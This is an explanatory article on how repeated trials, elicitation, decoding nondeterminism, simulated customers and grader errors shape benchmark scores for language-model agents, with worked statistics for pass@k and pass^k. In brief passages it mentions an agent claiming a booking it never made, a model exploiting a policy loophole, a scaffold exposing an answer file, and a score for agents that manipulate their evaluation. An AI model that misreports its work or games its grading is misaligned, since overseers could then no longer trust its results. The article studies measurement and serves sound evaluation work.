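# Elicitation and repeated trials in benchmarks of language model agents

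## Agents, trials and what a benchmark score stands for

A language model agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as looking up a record, editing a file or issuing a refund. Developers, buyers and government institutes test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for grading each one. They usually publish a single figure, the share of tasks that the agent completed. An agent that gets the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, so testers repeat trials to find out how much the results vary. The agent may also do far better or worse depending on the prompt, the tools and the amount of computation that the testers give it. Elicitation is the work of finding settings that bring out what the model can do. A reader who sees a score rise from 55% to 62% therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether the agent improved, the testers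 put more effort into elicitation, or the increase was due to luck.

### A booking change, part by part

Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket asks an airline to change her flight. The airline's policy forbids changes to such tickets, though she may cancel and book again. The benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is built around requests of this kind, and most tests of customer-service agents have the same parts.

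The model reads and writes text, including requests to run a tool. The scaffold is the program around it that sets the prompt, carries out the tool requests, feeds the results back and determines when to stop. The agent is the model and scaffold together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent tests both. Many sources call the scaffold a "harness", which causes some confusion with the separate term "evaluation harness". Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, use "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that hosts the agent, records what happens and handles the grading.

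The airline agent has thirteen tools, six of which can change the database. That database is the agent's environment and holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent also gets a policy document. The software enforces some of the policy's rules, for instance by rejecting a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. The agent has to apply others itself, such as the baggage allowance for each class of member.

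A second language model plays the customer. Its hidden instruction specifies who the customer is, what she wants and what she would settle for. The model has access to the conversation but not to the agent's tool calls.

When the conversation ends, the grader makes two checks. The database must match the one end state that the instruction and the policy allow, and the agent's messages must contain the information the task required. Each check yields 1 or 0, and the result is their product, so the agent must satisfy both to pass. Polite phrasing does not raise the score. In Anthropic's version of the example, the grade depends on whether the reservation exists in the database, even if the agent writes that it has booked the flight.

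A pass still only approximates good service. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could pass after processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires. Conversely, Anthropic reports that the grader failed Claude Opus 4.5 on a flight-booking task from the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, after the model found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result.

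### Trials, sessions and elicitation

A trial, also called a "run" or "sample", is one complete attempt at one task from a fresh start. Here, it begins with the original database and covers everything from the customer's first message to the grader's verdict. The fresh start matters because a cancellation left in the database from an earlier trial would give the agent a different task.

"Session" has several meanings. hamel.dev's *evals faq*, a guide for people who build products on language models, uses it for one user's exchange with a system. For repeated trials, two other senses matter more. A session can be a batch of trials that testers run close together in time on the same infrastructure, or a stretch of work across which an agent keeps its memory. Readers of a report that mentions "ten sessions" need to know which sense applies.

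Elicitation means bringing out a model's ability without building a new model. Testers can rewrite the prompt, add tools, swap the scaffold, allow more attempts or raise the token budget, which is the limit on how many tokens (word fragments) an agent can process in one trial. Sometimes they fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. For the booking agent, elicitation might be as simple as telling it to reread the policy before every change to the database.

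*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines capability elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training, in order to measure them at a level relevant to the purpose of the test. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. Under its definition, elicitation need not aim for the highest score anyone could get. The guide also warns that poor elicitation can mislead in both directions: default settings may hide an ability, and tuning them too closely to the test may inflate it. Agentic evaluations fall formally outside the guide's scope, although the Network says that its practices apply to many of them. The UK's AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer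 poorly from one model or task to another.

### What makes a benchmark operational

The booking test is the kind of test often called an operational benchmark, but the field has no agreed meaning for the term. In *OfficePrism* (2026), operations are 420 office tasks within a single business function, and both the agent's writing and the state of a database are graded. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests operational planning in the military sense. A model reads a packet of staff documents and writes a brief, which a second model grades against a list of expert requirements. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) proposes an "operational layer" of tests between fixed prompts and studies in real clinics. In the survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), operations means running computer networks and IT systems.

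The survey cautions that operational vocabulary does not make a benchmark realistic. A model can answer questions about incident logs without having to decide what to look up next, so a high score on such questions is only weak evidence that it can do the job. A working definition of an operational benchmark is therefore a set of tasks in which an agent does a job in a working environment and a grader checks the result. Customer service, business workflows, software maintenance and network tasks all fit this definition. MA-Bench mostly does not, despite its operational subject matter, because the model does not change anything in an environment.

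### What one trial can show

Fix the agent, its settings, the task and the grader. There is then some chance that a trial ends in success, and this success probability, written p, is the basic quantity behind every score. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define it as an average:

p(x) = E[r(x, y)]

Here x is the task, y is the course one trial takes, and r is 1 if the grader passes the trial and 0 otherwise. The average is over all the courses the trial might have taken, including the different things the simulated customer might have said. For a given task, p is a fixed but unknown number. Repeating the trial can change the outcome but not p.

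The value of p therefore depends on the agent and the grader as well as the task. On the same booking request, p will be different for another agent, for the same model in another scaffold, and for the same agent under a stricter grader. *OfficePrism* gives results for 124 configurations of model, harness and package, with pass rates from 22.6% to 76.4%. That spread is not a ranking of models, because it also reflects differences in harness and package.

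A single trial reveals very little about p. If the booking agent succeeds with probability 0.7, a tester who runs the task once sees only a pass or a fail. Testers usually deal with this by averaging over tasks, running each one once and reporting the share of passes. This share estimates the average success probability across the benchmark, also known as pass@1.

Agents with the same average score can differ in how consistently they succeed on each task. In a hypothetical benchmark of 50 tasks, two agents both score 60%. One has a 0.6 probability of success on every task, while the other always succeeds on 30 tasks and always fails on the remaining 20. If the whole benchmark is run again, the second agent will score exactly 60% again, but the first agent's score will typically be about seven percentage points away from its average. An airline would much prefer the second agent because it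 could send those 20 kinds of request to a human. One trial per task cannot distinguish the two agents, so measures such as pass@k (at least one success in k trials) and pass^k (success in all k) use several trials of each task.

### One score, three questions

People who quote a score of 60% on a 50-task benchmark may be using it to answer any of three questions: how often the agent succeeds on those tasks, how often it would succeed on other tasks of the same kind, or what it could do with better elicitation. Improving the answer takes different work for each question.

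*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of tasks, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu note that testers can make the uncertainty in an estimate of benchmark accuracy as small as they like by running enough independent trials. In the invented example, ten trials per task would cut the typical error for the agent with p = 0.6 from about seven points to about two.

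Repeating the same tasks is not enough to measure generalized accuracy, because even if the testers knew p exactly on all 50 tasks, they would have no direct information about requests that the benchmark left out. They need more tasks, and tasks that resemble what the agent will meet. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, three quarters of requests are hard and the agent succeeds on them with probability 0.2, while the rest are easy and it succeeds with probability 0.8. Its overall success rate is then 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. A benchmark with equal numbers of hard and easy tasks would put the same agent at 0.5, even with a thousand trials of each task. NIST also notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Its data come from question-answering tests of 22 models, but the reasoning does not depend on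 that format.

An agent's probability of success, p, depends on the test conditions. A thousand trials with a clumsy prompt give a very precise estimate of p for that prompt, but they don't show how well the agent would do under better conditions. To find that out, the testers have to change the conditions and measure again.

Whether weak elicitation counts as an error depends on what the score is for. Kirgis and colleagues consider a token limit that stops an agent too early in a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the test is meant to measure the agent's general capacity, the limit distorts the score. If it is meant to measure one particular combination of model, scaffold and budget, the limit is part of what is measured, and the only concern is whether the result carries over to other settings. An airline that buys a finished booking agent needs the second kind of measurement,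 because it wants to know how the product performs with the vendor's settings.

### Random error and bias

Statisticians distinguish random error from bias in an estimate. Random error makes some repetitions too high and others too low, and its effect on the average shrinks with more repetitions. Bias shifts every repetition in the same direction.

After n independent trials of a single task, random error typically puts the observed pass rate about √(p(1−p)/n) away from p. With p = 0.7, this error is about 14 percentage points after ten trials and 1.4 after a thousand, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many trials. More trials do not reduce bias. If something in the set-up makes the agent fail, it will do so in every trial, and the extra trials will make the wrong figure look more trustworthy.

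Such faults are common. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which runs agents several times on each task, lists the faults its team found in its own scaffold for GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks often involve web browsing and attached files. One missing import made the agent fail every task with an .xlsx spreadsheet, which lowered its scores. The agent could also open a directory containing a file with the correct answer, which could raise them.

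The booking benchmark has had more serious problems. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs of 13 agents on the airline tasks of τ-bench and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine contradicted the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. When they left those tasks out, the average pass^5, the chance that five trials of a task all succeed, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The method accounts for some of that rise, because the search began with tasks that almost every agent failed. But the team checked the flagged tasks by hand, and a separate group had already found many of the same problems. The averages imply that the agents passed about ten tasks reliably both before and after the correction, so almost none of the reliable passes came from the flawed tasks. Kirgis and colleagues describe the gap as under-elicitation,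 which is a loose use of the term, because the fault lay in the tasks and the agents were not given a better prompt or a larger budget.

Repeated trials can help to find a bias, though they cannot remove it. While building their benchmark, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected every task with few or no successes. Anthropic advises that if today's strongest models fail a task in all of many trials, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

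That check catches only faults that make success impossible, so it can miss errors caused by the simulated customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human users in tests of this kind, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures how far the behaviour of simulated and human customers diverges on the 165 τ-bench tasks. If simulated customers explain themselves more clearly than real ones, say, or give up sooner, the difference affects every trial and can make the score wrong even when no task has a success rate of zero. Testers can measure that error only by having people play the customer.

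## Why identical trials end differently

Suppose a tester gives the booking request to the same agent ten times, each time from the same fresh start, and six trials pass and four fail. The trials must have diverged somewhere after the start. The difference can come from the sampling of the model's words, the server's arithmetic, the response of a tool or network connection, the simulated customer's messages, or the grader's verdict. The tester can remove some of this variation, but less than the available settings suggest.

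### How the model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the tester sets. At T = 1, the software draws the next token from the model's unadjusted probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting software takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

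Some of these choices are very close. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows a point in one answer where the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. At T = 1, trials would split between the two words in about those proportions, and halving the temperature would raise "know" only to about 56%. An agent may write thousands of tokens in a trial, so two trials with sampling switched on will almost certainly choose differently at some point.

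Testers can fix the random seed so that the software repeats the same sequence of random numbers, but this works only if everything else repeats too. Yuan and colleagues note that a change in the order of computation can alter the sequence even with the same seed.

### Rounding errors at temperature 0

Greedy decoding often produces different text from the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. This happens because computers round the numbers they add, and the rounded total depends on the order of the additions.

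Yuan and colleagues give an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format that model servers commonly use. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If the software adds 0.0016 to 1, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also gives 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, their total of 0.0043 is just large enough for the final result to round up to 1.0078. FP32, a 32-bit format with finer steps, gives the same answer in both orders.

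Each logit is computed with many additions, and small errors can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. In the example above, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in a second greedy run on the same question, so the model continued with "have" instead of the word it picked in the first run.

The order of addition changes because servers process requests from several users together in a batch. LMSYS explains in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that the size of the batch affects how the software splits long sums into blocks. The same prompt can therefore go through different arithmetic depending on how many other people are using the server, which varies and which customers cannot control. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that this is the main reason hosted models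 give varying answers. Willison (2025), who quotes their post, notes that they rejected the common explanation that answers vary because parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. A pass through a model usually contains no addition that depends on which core finishes first.

Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the routines slow matrix multiplication by about 20%, and results can still differ between types of processor. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists driver versions and library updates as further causes. A team that runs a model on its own hardware can keep all these factors fixed, while a tester who uses a hosted model usually depends on what the provider offers.

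Yuan and colleagues measured how much rounding changes scores by running four small models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The effect was largest on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, where one reasoning model's score had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems, across the 12 settings. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was only about one point, even though more than 90% of its answers differed in wording between settings. With FP32, only 2.2% of the answers differed, but the format doubles memory use and running time.

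Yuan and colleagues also conclude that rounding adds variation when sampling is on, but their evidence is weaker. With 16 runs per setting on AIME'24, the reasoning model's average score varied more across settings in BF16 than in FP32 (1.72 points against 1.18). With 64 runs, it varied less in BF16 (0.37 against 0.74). Random sampling alone could produce differences of this size on 30 problems. For an agent that samples at a high temperature, rounding may add very little variation.

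### Ten runs of the same benchmark

Mathematics problems of this kind need no tools. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the spread for agents that repair software, using SWE-bench Verified. In each of this benchmark's 500 tasks, an agent tries to resolve a GitHub issue, and automated unit tests check the repair.

They tested three models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it fine-tuned for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. The team ran each model in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. Nano-agent is a minimal scaffold that the team wrote itself, while R2E-Gym has more features and was used to train DeepSWE-preview. The team tested every pairing both at the temperature the model's developers suggest and at 0. It ran each of the resulting 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for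 a total of 60,000 trials.

The table gives the average score over ten runs and the standard deviation between runs, both in percent. A run is one pass through the whole benchmark.

| Model and scaffold | Suggested temperature | Result at that temperature | Result at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
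| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 points in the steadiest configuration to 6.0 in the least steady. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at temperature 1.0, for instance, scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. These ranges overstate how much two runs usually differ, because the gap between best and worst grows with the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the extremes of ten runs are typically about 4.6 points apart, while two runs picked at random differ by about 1.7 on average. Even so, a developer who runs the old and new versions of an agent once each could easily see a two-point gain when nothing has improved.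 Bjarnason and colleagues use their figures to calculate how many runs such a comparison needs.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the spread. If it had made the agents repeatable, the standard deviation would have fallen to near zero, but it rose in four of the six pairings and stayed the same in two. The spread remained both for the two models on the team's own servers and for Devstral-2, which ran through its developer's hosted service. The rises may be due to chance, since ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value.

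Setting the temperature to 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, while the other models' averages moved by less than two points. Anyone who tests DeepSWE-preview at temperature 0 to get repeatable results is therefore measuring a much weaker agent, and the estimate is still noisy.

### From one word to a failed task

Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two trials of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 1.0 and token 32 at temperature 0. Greedy decoding delayed the first difference, but in both cases it came within the first 1% of the trial.

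In one example, the task was to change Django, a web framework, so that programmers could loop directly over the pages of its Paginator class. Two trials of Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, both at temperature 0, began with the same 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check".

The first agent searched only the file it assumed held the class. The second searched the whole directory and read more of the surrounding code. Both found the right file, but the first failed because it put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax. The second put the method in the correct place and passed.

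The change affected later steps because a language model chooses each token based on all the text before it. The different wording changed the probabilities of the next words, and then the tool call. The tool's output went back into the text, so the two agents were soon working from different information. Because neither scaffold shortened or summarised the conversation, every difference stayed in the text until the end.

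Bjarnason and colleagues picked the Django pair because its two trials had opposite outcomes. Almost all pairs of trials diverge early, but many still reach the same result because there is usually more than one way to repair a bug. An early difference in wording allows the outcomes to differ, but it doesn't show when the agent made the decision that settled the result, which could be much later.

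In business software, an early difference can also persist in the environment. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) tested agents that operate 23 business applications through a web browser. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to enter a company as a customer in an accounting program. It also filled in a contact person's name, and the program created an individual customer instead. The agent then attached two invoices and a payment to that record. A later balance report showed the expected $55,000, which the agent took as confirmation. The check for the customer record was worth only 1 of the task's 33 points, but the agent lost 10 because of the mistake, since other checks looked for records under the company's name.

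In *SaaS-Bench*, an agent's score on the same task can vary widely between trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried a personnel task three times and earned 0, 21% and 68% of the available points. On an expenses task, Qwen 3.6 Plus earned 80%, 70% and 10%, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro earned 10% every time. Shi, Li and colleagues attribute the variation to decisions such as which application to open first, or whether to retry a failed operation. An agent that spends 50 steps on a dead end may not have enough steps left to recover. They chose these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the results don't show how often scores vary this much.

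### How errors add up over many steps

If an agent must get every step of a task right, small error rates build up. With a 0.99 chance of success at each of 50 steps, and with errors independent of one another, the chance of finishing is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Shi, Li and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why agents that earn up to 44% of the points complete fewer than 4% of the tasks. Even an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 checks has only about a 54% chance of passing all of them (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54).

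The chance that two trials of a task end differently rises with the number of steps and then falls. With the same 1% error rate, it is about 9% for a 5-step task and 48% for a 50-step task. At 300 steps it is back down to 9%, because nearly every trial fails.

If steps aren't independent and equally hard, their average error rate doesn't determine how often an agent finishes. Suppose that 1% of trials go wrong from the first step and stay wrong, while the other 99% go perfectly. Every step has a 1% error rate, but the agent finishes 99% of the time. Now suppose that 49 of 50 steps always succeed and the other succeeds half the time. The average error rate is still 1%, but the agent finishes only half the time. Agents can also notice and undo errors, which raises their chances of finishing, or meet harder steps near the end, which lowers them. In *SaaS-Bench*, every model passed a smaller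 share of the late checks than of the early ones.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, compared the independence calculation with data. They grouped 396 tasks by how long each would take a person, from under five minutes to over two hours, and ran ten open-weight models on each task three times in each of two scaffolds. After removing duplicates, they had 23,392 trials. In the simpler scaffold, the average pass rate was 76.3% on the shortest tasks and 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% on the successively longer groups. The type of work mattered as much as its length. On a measure that gives partial credit, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while scores on document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

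Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, but their results for ten models are mixed. One of their examples is Qwen3 30B, which passed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If tasks in the 30-to-120-minute group take four times as many steps as the shortest ones, its predicted pass rate there is 0.758⁴, or 33%, and it passed 22.2%. Only one other model falls below the prediction in that group, GLM-4.5 Air, and it does so by less than its margin of error. In the 5-to-30-minute group, where they assume twice as many steps, six of the ten models fall short, one of them only just. These multipliers are also doubtful because, by their own account, a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

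One explanation is that an agent that makes a mistake tends to stick with it. The evidence cited for this is that GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its trials on the shortest tasks, and 25% on the longest, without completing even the first subtask. But errors have had little time to build up by the first subtask, so a simpler explanation is that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

They also report that variance was about two and a half times as high on the longer tasks for the four strongest models. They interpret this as run-to-run variability, but they computed the variance across different tasks. Most of the increase follows from the lower pass rates. MiniMax M2.5, for example, passed 93.9% of the shorter tasks and 83.2% of the longer ones. The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome is p(1−p), where p is the pass rate, so this drop alone multiplies the variance by 2.4. The study is good evidence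 that these models pass fewer long tasks, but it doesn't show whether repeated trials of the same task end differently more often when the task is long.

### Tools, networks and simulated customers

Shi, Li and colleagues argue that the environment cannot explain the swings in their results, because they reset every application before each trial. But a reset fixes only the starting point, and during the trial a page may load more slowly than before, or an application may save a change after the agent has moved on. They themselves mention delayed processing and outdated page contents as hazards for agents that use business software. The reset therefore does not rule out the environment as a cause, though the agents' own choices are still the more likely explanation for a swing from 0 to 68%.

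Some tests deliberately include a changing environment. A third of the tasks in *Beyond pass@1* rely on live web search, where the same query can return different pages from day to day. Khanal and colleagues allowed for this with tolerant grading, such as accepting any figure within a range. Software and document tasks used only local files, so the network could not affect those results.

Network services can also stop a trial altogether. In the pilot for the study, three models on free plans used up their daily quota after the short tasks and before the long ones. Their apparent pass rates rose by up to 15%, because the missing trials were on the harder tasks. Two other models were unavailable throughout. Khanal and colleagues regard such failures as part of an agent's reliability. This makes sense for a company buying a finished service, since its customers will notice an outage whatever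 the cause. But a trial that never ran gives a tester no information about the agent's success probability, and leaving it out of the average can bias the score. Khanal and colleagues recommend publishing the share of planned trials that ran to the end.

The main study switched to paid plans, and requests for some models could go to any of 14 or more providers. This solved the availability problem, but it may also have increased the variation from rounding, because different providers may use different hardware and batch sizes. A provider may also update a hosted model between sets of trials.

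In customer-service benchmarks, the simulated customer also varies between trials, because its words are sampled too. The woman with the basic economy ticket may say at once that she would accept a cancellation in one trial, but mention it only if the agent asks in another. The second conversation is harder for the agent, even though the database and the customer's hidden instruction are the same.

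A τ-bench pass rate reflects variation in both the simulated customer and the agent, and extra trials average over both without separating them. Setting the customer's temperature to 0 would remove only some of the customer's variation, for the same reasons that it removes only some of an agent's. Replaying recorded customer messages works until the agent asks a question that the recording does not answer. Whether to remove the variation depends on the purpose of the test. An airline would want to include it, because real customers phrase the same request in many ways. A developer comparing two models might prefer to hold the customer as steady as possible.

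### Errors in tasks and grading

The remaining differences come from the measurement. A program that compares two databases returns the same result every time, but it can be consistently wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 airline tasks, close to the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues found.

A wrong answer key only biases the score, but an ambiguous task description can also make the results vary from trial to trial. If a customer's request has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent that chooses the accepted reading in half its trials will look unreliable, although it served the customer sensibly each time. Princeton also publishes results for the 26 tasks that remain after it removes the faulty ones.

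A language model used as a grader can give different verdicts on the same record. Some checks in *SaaS-Bench* use such a grader, for example to judge the quality of a report. To find out how much this matters, a tester can grade one record twice and compare the difference with that between two separate trials. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on logs of agents doing research. It scores how an agent handles evidence, on scales from 0 to 1, and is not an operational benchmark. A language model extracts statements from the log and answers narrow questions about them, and ordinary code computes the scores. The table gives the average difference between two scores.

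| What the score measures | Same record, graded twice | Same agent, run twice | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs rest on results the agent has seen | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Experiments answer stated questions | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Agent responds when evidence contradicts an idea | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Agent avoids manipulating the evaluation | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The difference between two trials includes grading noise, because the grader reads each record separately. If grading noise is independent of the other variation between trials, the squares of the two can be added. By that rough calculation, grading accounts for just over a tenth of the squared difference between trials in the first two rows, nearly half in the third, and about 40% in the last. The third row's figures are uncertain because they rest on only 12 pairs of gradings and 10 pairs of trials.

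Using a different grader can change scores more than running the same grader again. When Shi, Ji and colleagues had a second language model grade 12 records from a chip-design benchmark, the scores for well-founded beliefs changed by 0.16 on average. Scores from two trials of the same agent differed by 0.12, though on a different set of records. Testers can make both checks on saved logs without running the agent again.

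## Turning repeated trials into measures of reliability

When the booking agent passes seven of ten trials, a developer may be pleased that it can do the task at all, while an airline will worry about the three failures. Testers can summarise the same trials to show either whether the agent can do the task or how reliably it does it.

Take a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p, and imagine k independent trials under fixed conditions. The chance that all of them succeed is p^k. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averages over a benchmark's tasks give the three standard measures:

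pass@1 = average of p

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average of p^k

At k = 1 all three are the same. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks on which the agent ever succeeds, and pass^k falls towards the share on which it never fails.

The two measures come from different kinds of work, programming and customer service. Milletarì and Kundu trace the standard estimate of pass@k to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). A programmer who can test every attempt needs only one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in June 2024. In customer service, an agent usually gets one attempt per customer, and succeeding with the next customer does not fix a booking it got wrong for the first.

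### Estimates from a limited number of trials

Testers never know p. They know that the agent succeeded c times in n trials, and the obvious step is to put c/n into the formulas above. With seven passes in ten, that gives 0.7³ = 0.343 for pass^3 and 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 for pass@3. Both estimates are biased. The unbiased ones are

pass@k: 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Ten trials contain C(10, 3) = 120 different groups of three. Of these, C(7, 3) = 35 consist entirely of passes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.292. Only one group consists entirely of failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 0.992.

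The simple formula gives a biased estimate because cubing 0.7 is equivalent to drawing three trials from the ten with replacement. The same pass can be drawn two or three times and counted as evidence that the agent repeats its successes. Using groups of three different trials avoids this double counting. Each group is a sample of three independent trials, so over many repetitions of the experiment, the share of groups in which all three trials pass averages exactly p³.

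The bias also shows up when the true p is known. Suppose p is 0.7, so pass^3 is 0.343. Some sets of ten trials will have six passes and others eight. Cubing 0.6 and 0.8 gives 0.216 and 0.512, which average 0.364. This is too high because cubing raises the lucky result by more than it lowers the unlucky one. Over all possible sets of ten, the simple estimate averages 0.386. For pass@k, the simple estimate is too low on average, because 1 − (1 − p)^k curves in the opposite direction from p^k.

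The unbiased estimate of pass^k can be crude on a single task. It is zero if the agent passes fewer than k trials, and when k equals n, the number of trials run, it can only be 0 or 1. An agent that passes 19 of 20 trials gets the same pass^20 estimate, zero, as one that passes none. Testers need many more than k trials for a useful estimate on one task, though averaging over hundreds of tasks can make up for crude estimates on each.

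### Why k has to come before the average

The two hypothetical agents from earlier both have a pass@1 of 0.6. The first has a 0.6 chance of passing each task, while the second always passes 60% of tasks and always fails the rest. The first agent's pass^8 is 0.6⁸, or 0.017, and its pass@8 is 0.999. The second agent's pass^8 and pass@8 are both 0.6.

The calculation should raise each task's own success probability, p, to the k-th power and then average the results across tasks. Raising the published average to the eighth power instead gives 0.017 for both agents, which is too low by a factor of 36 for the second. The average of p^k is never lower than the k-th power of the average p, and the two are equal only if every task has the same p. For k = 2, the difference between them equals the variance of p across tasks.

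Pass^k equals the chance that the next k customers all get good service only if they all bring the same request. If eight customers each bring a request picked at random from the benchmark, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.017 with either agent. The second agent's only advantage is that its failures are more predictable.

### Twenty trials of 507 business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a large Microsoft study, measured both pass@k and pass^k. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, has 507 tasks in online retail, travel booking, car insurance, and internal support at an online bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated user, follows a written policy and changes records through tools. It passes only if the final records exactly match the expected state. On 30 tasks, the grader also checks the agent's last message. Each model attempted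 every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 trials per model.

GPT-5.4 passed 65.36% of its trials, and passed all 20 trials on 128 tasks, or 25.25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all 20 trials on about 0.02% of tasks (0.6536²⁰), or a tenth of one task. If it had always passed some tasks and always failed the others, it would have passed all 20 trials on 65.36% of tasks. The fall from 65% to 25% is steep, but much smaller than the average alone would suggest, because some tasks are far easier for GPT-5.4 than others.

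The table gives results for five of the 18 models. The last two columns count tasks directly.

| Model | pass@1 | Passed at least once in 20 | Passed all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 401 tasks (79.09%) | 241 tasks (47.53%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 462 tasks (91.12%) | 128 tasks (25.25%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 360 tasks (71.01%) | 231 tasks (45.56%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 476 tasks (93.89%) | 68 tasks (13.41%) |
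| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 453 tasks (89.35%) | 38 tasks (7.50%) |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are too close on pass@1 for the benchmark to distinguish them, yet Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 trials on nearly twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 closely resemble the hypothetical pair. They differ by one point on pass@1, but Astra passed some trials and failed others on only 129 tasks, compared with 408 for Kimi-K3.

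Kimi-K3 has the highest chance of succeeding at least once in 20 trials, but this is useful only if someone can tell which trial succeeded, and that may be hard. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed trials from 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed some records and ended the conversation normally, so the trial did not look like a failure on the surface.

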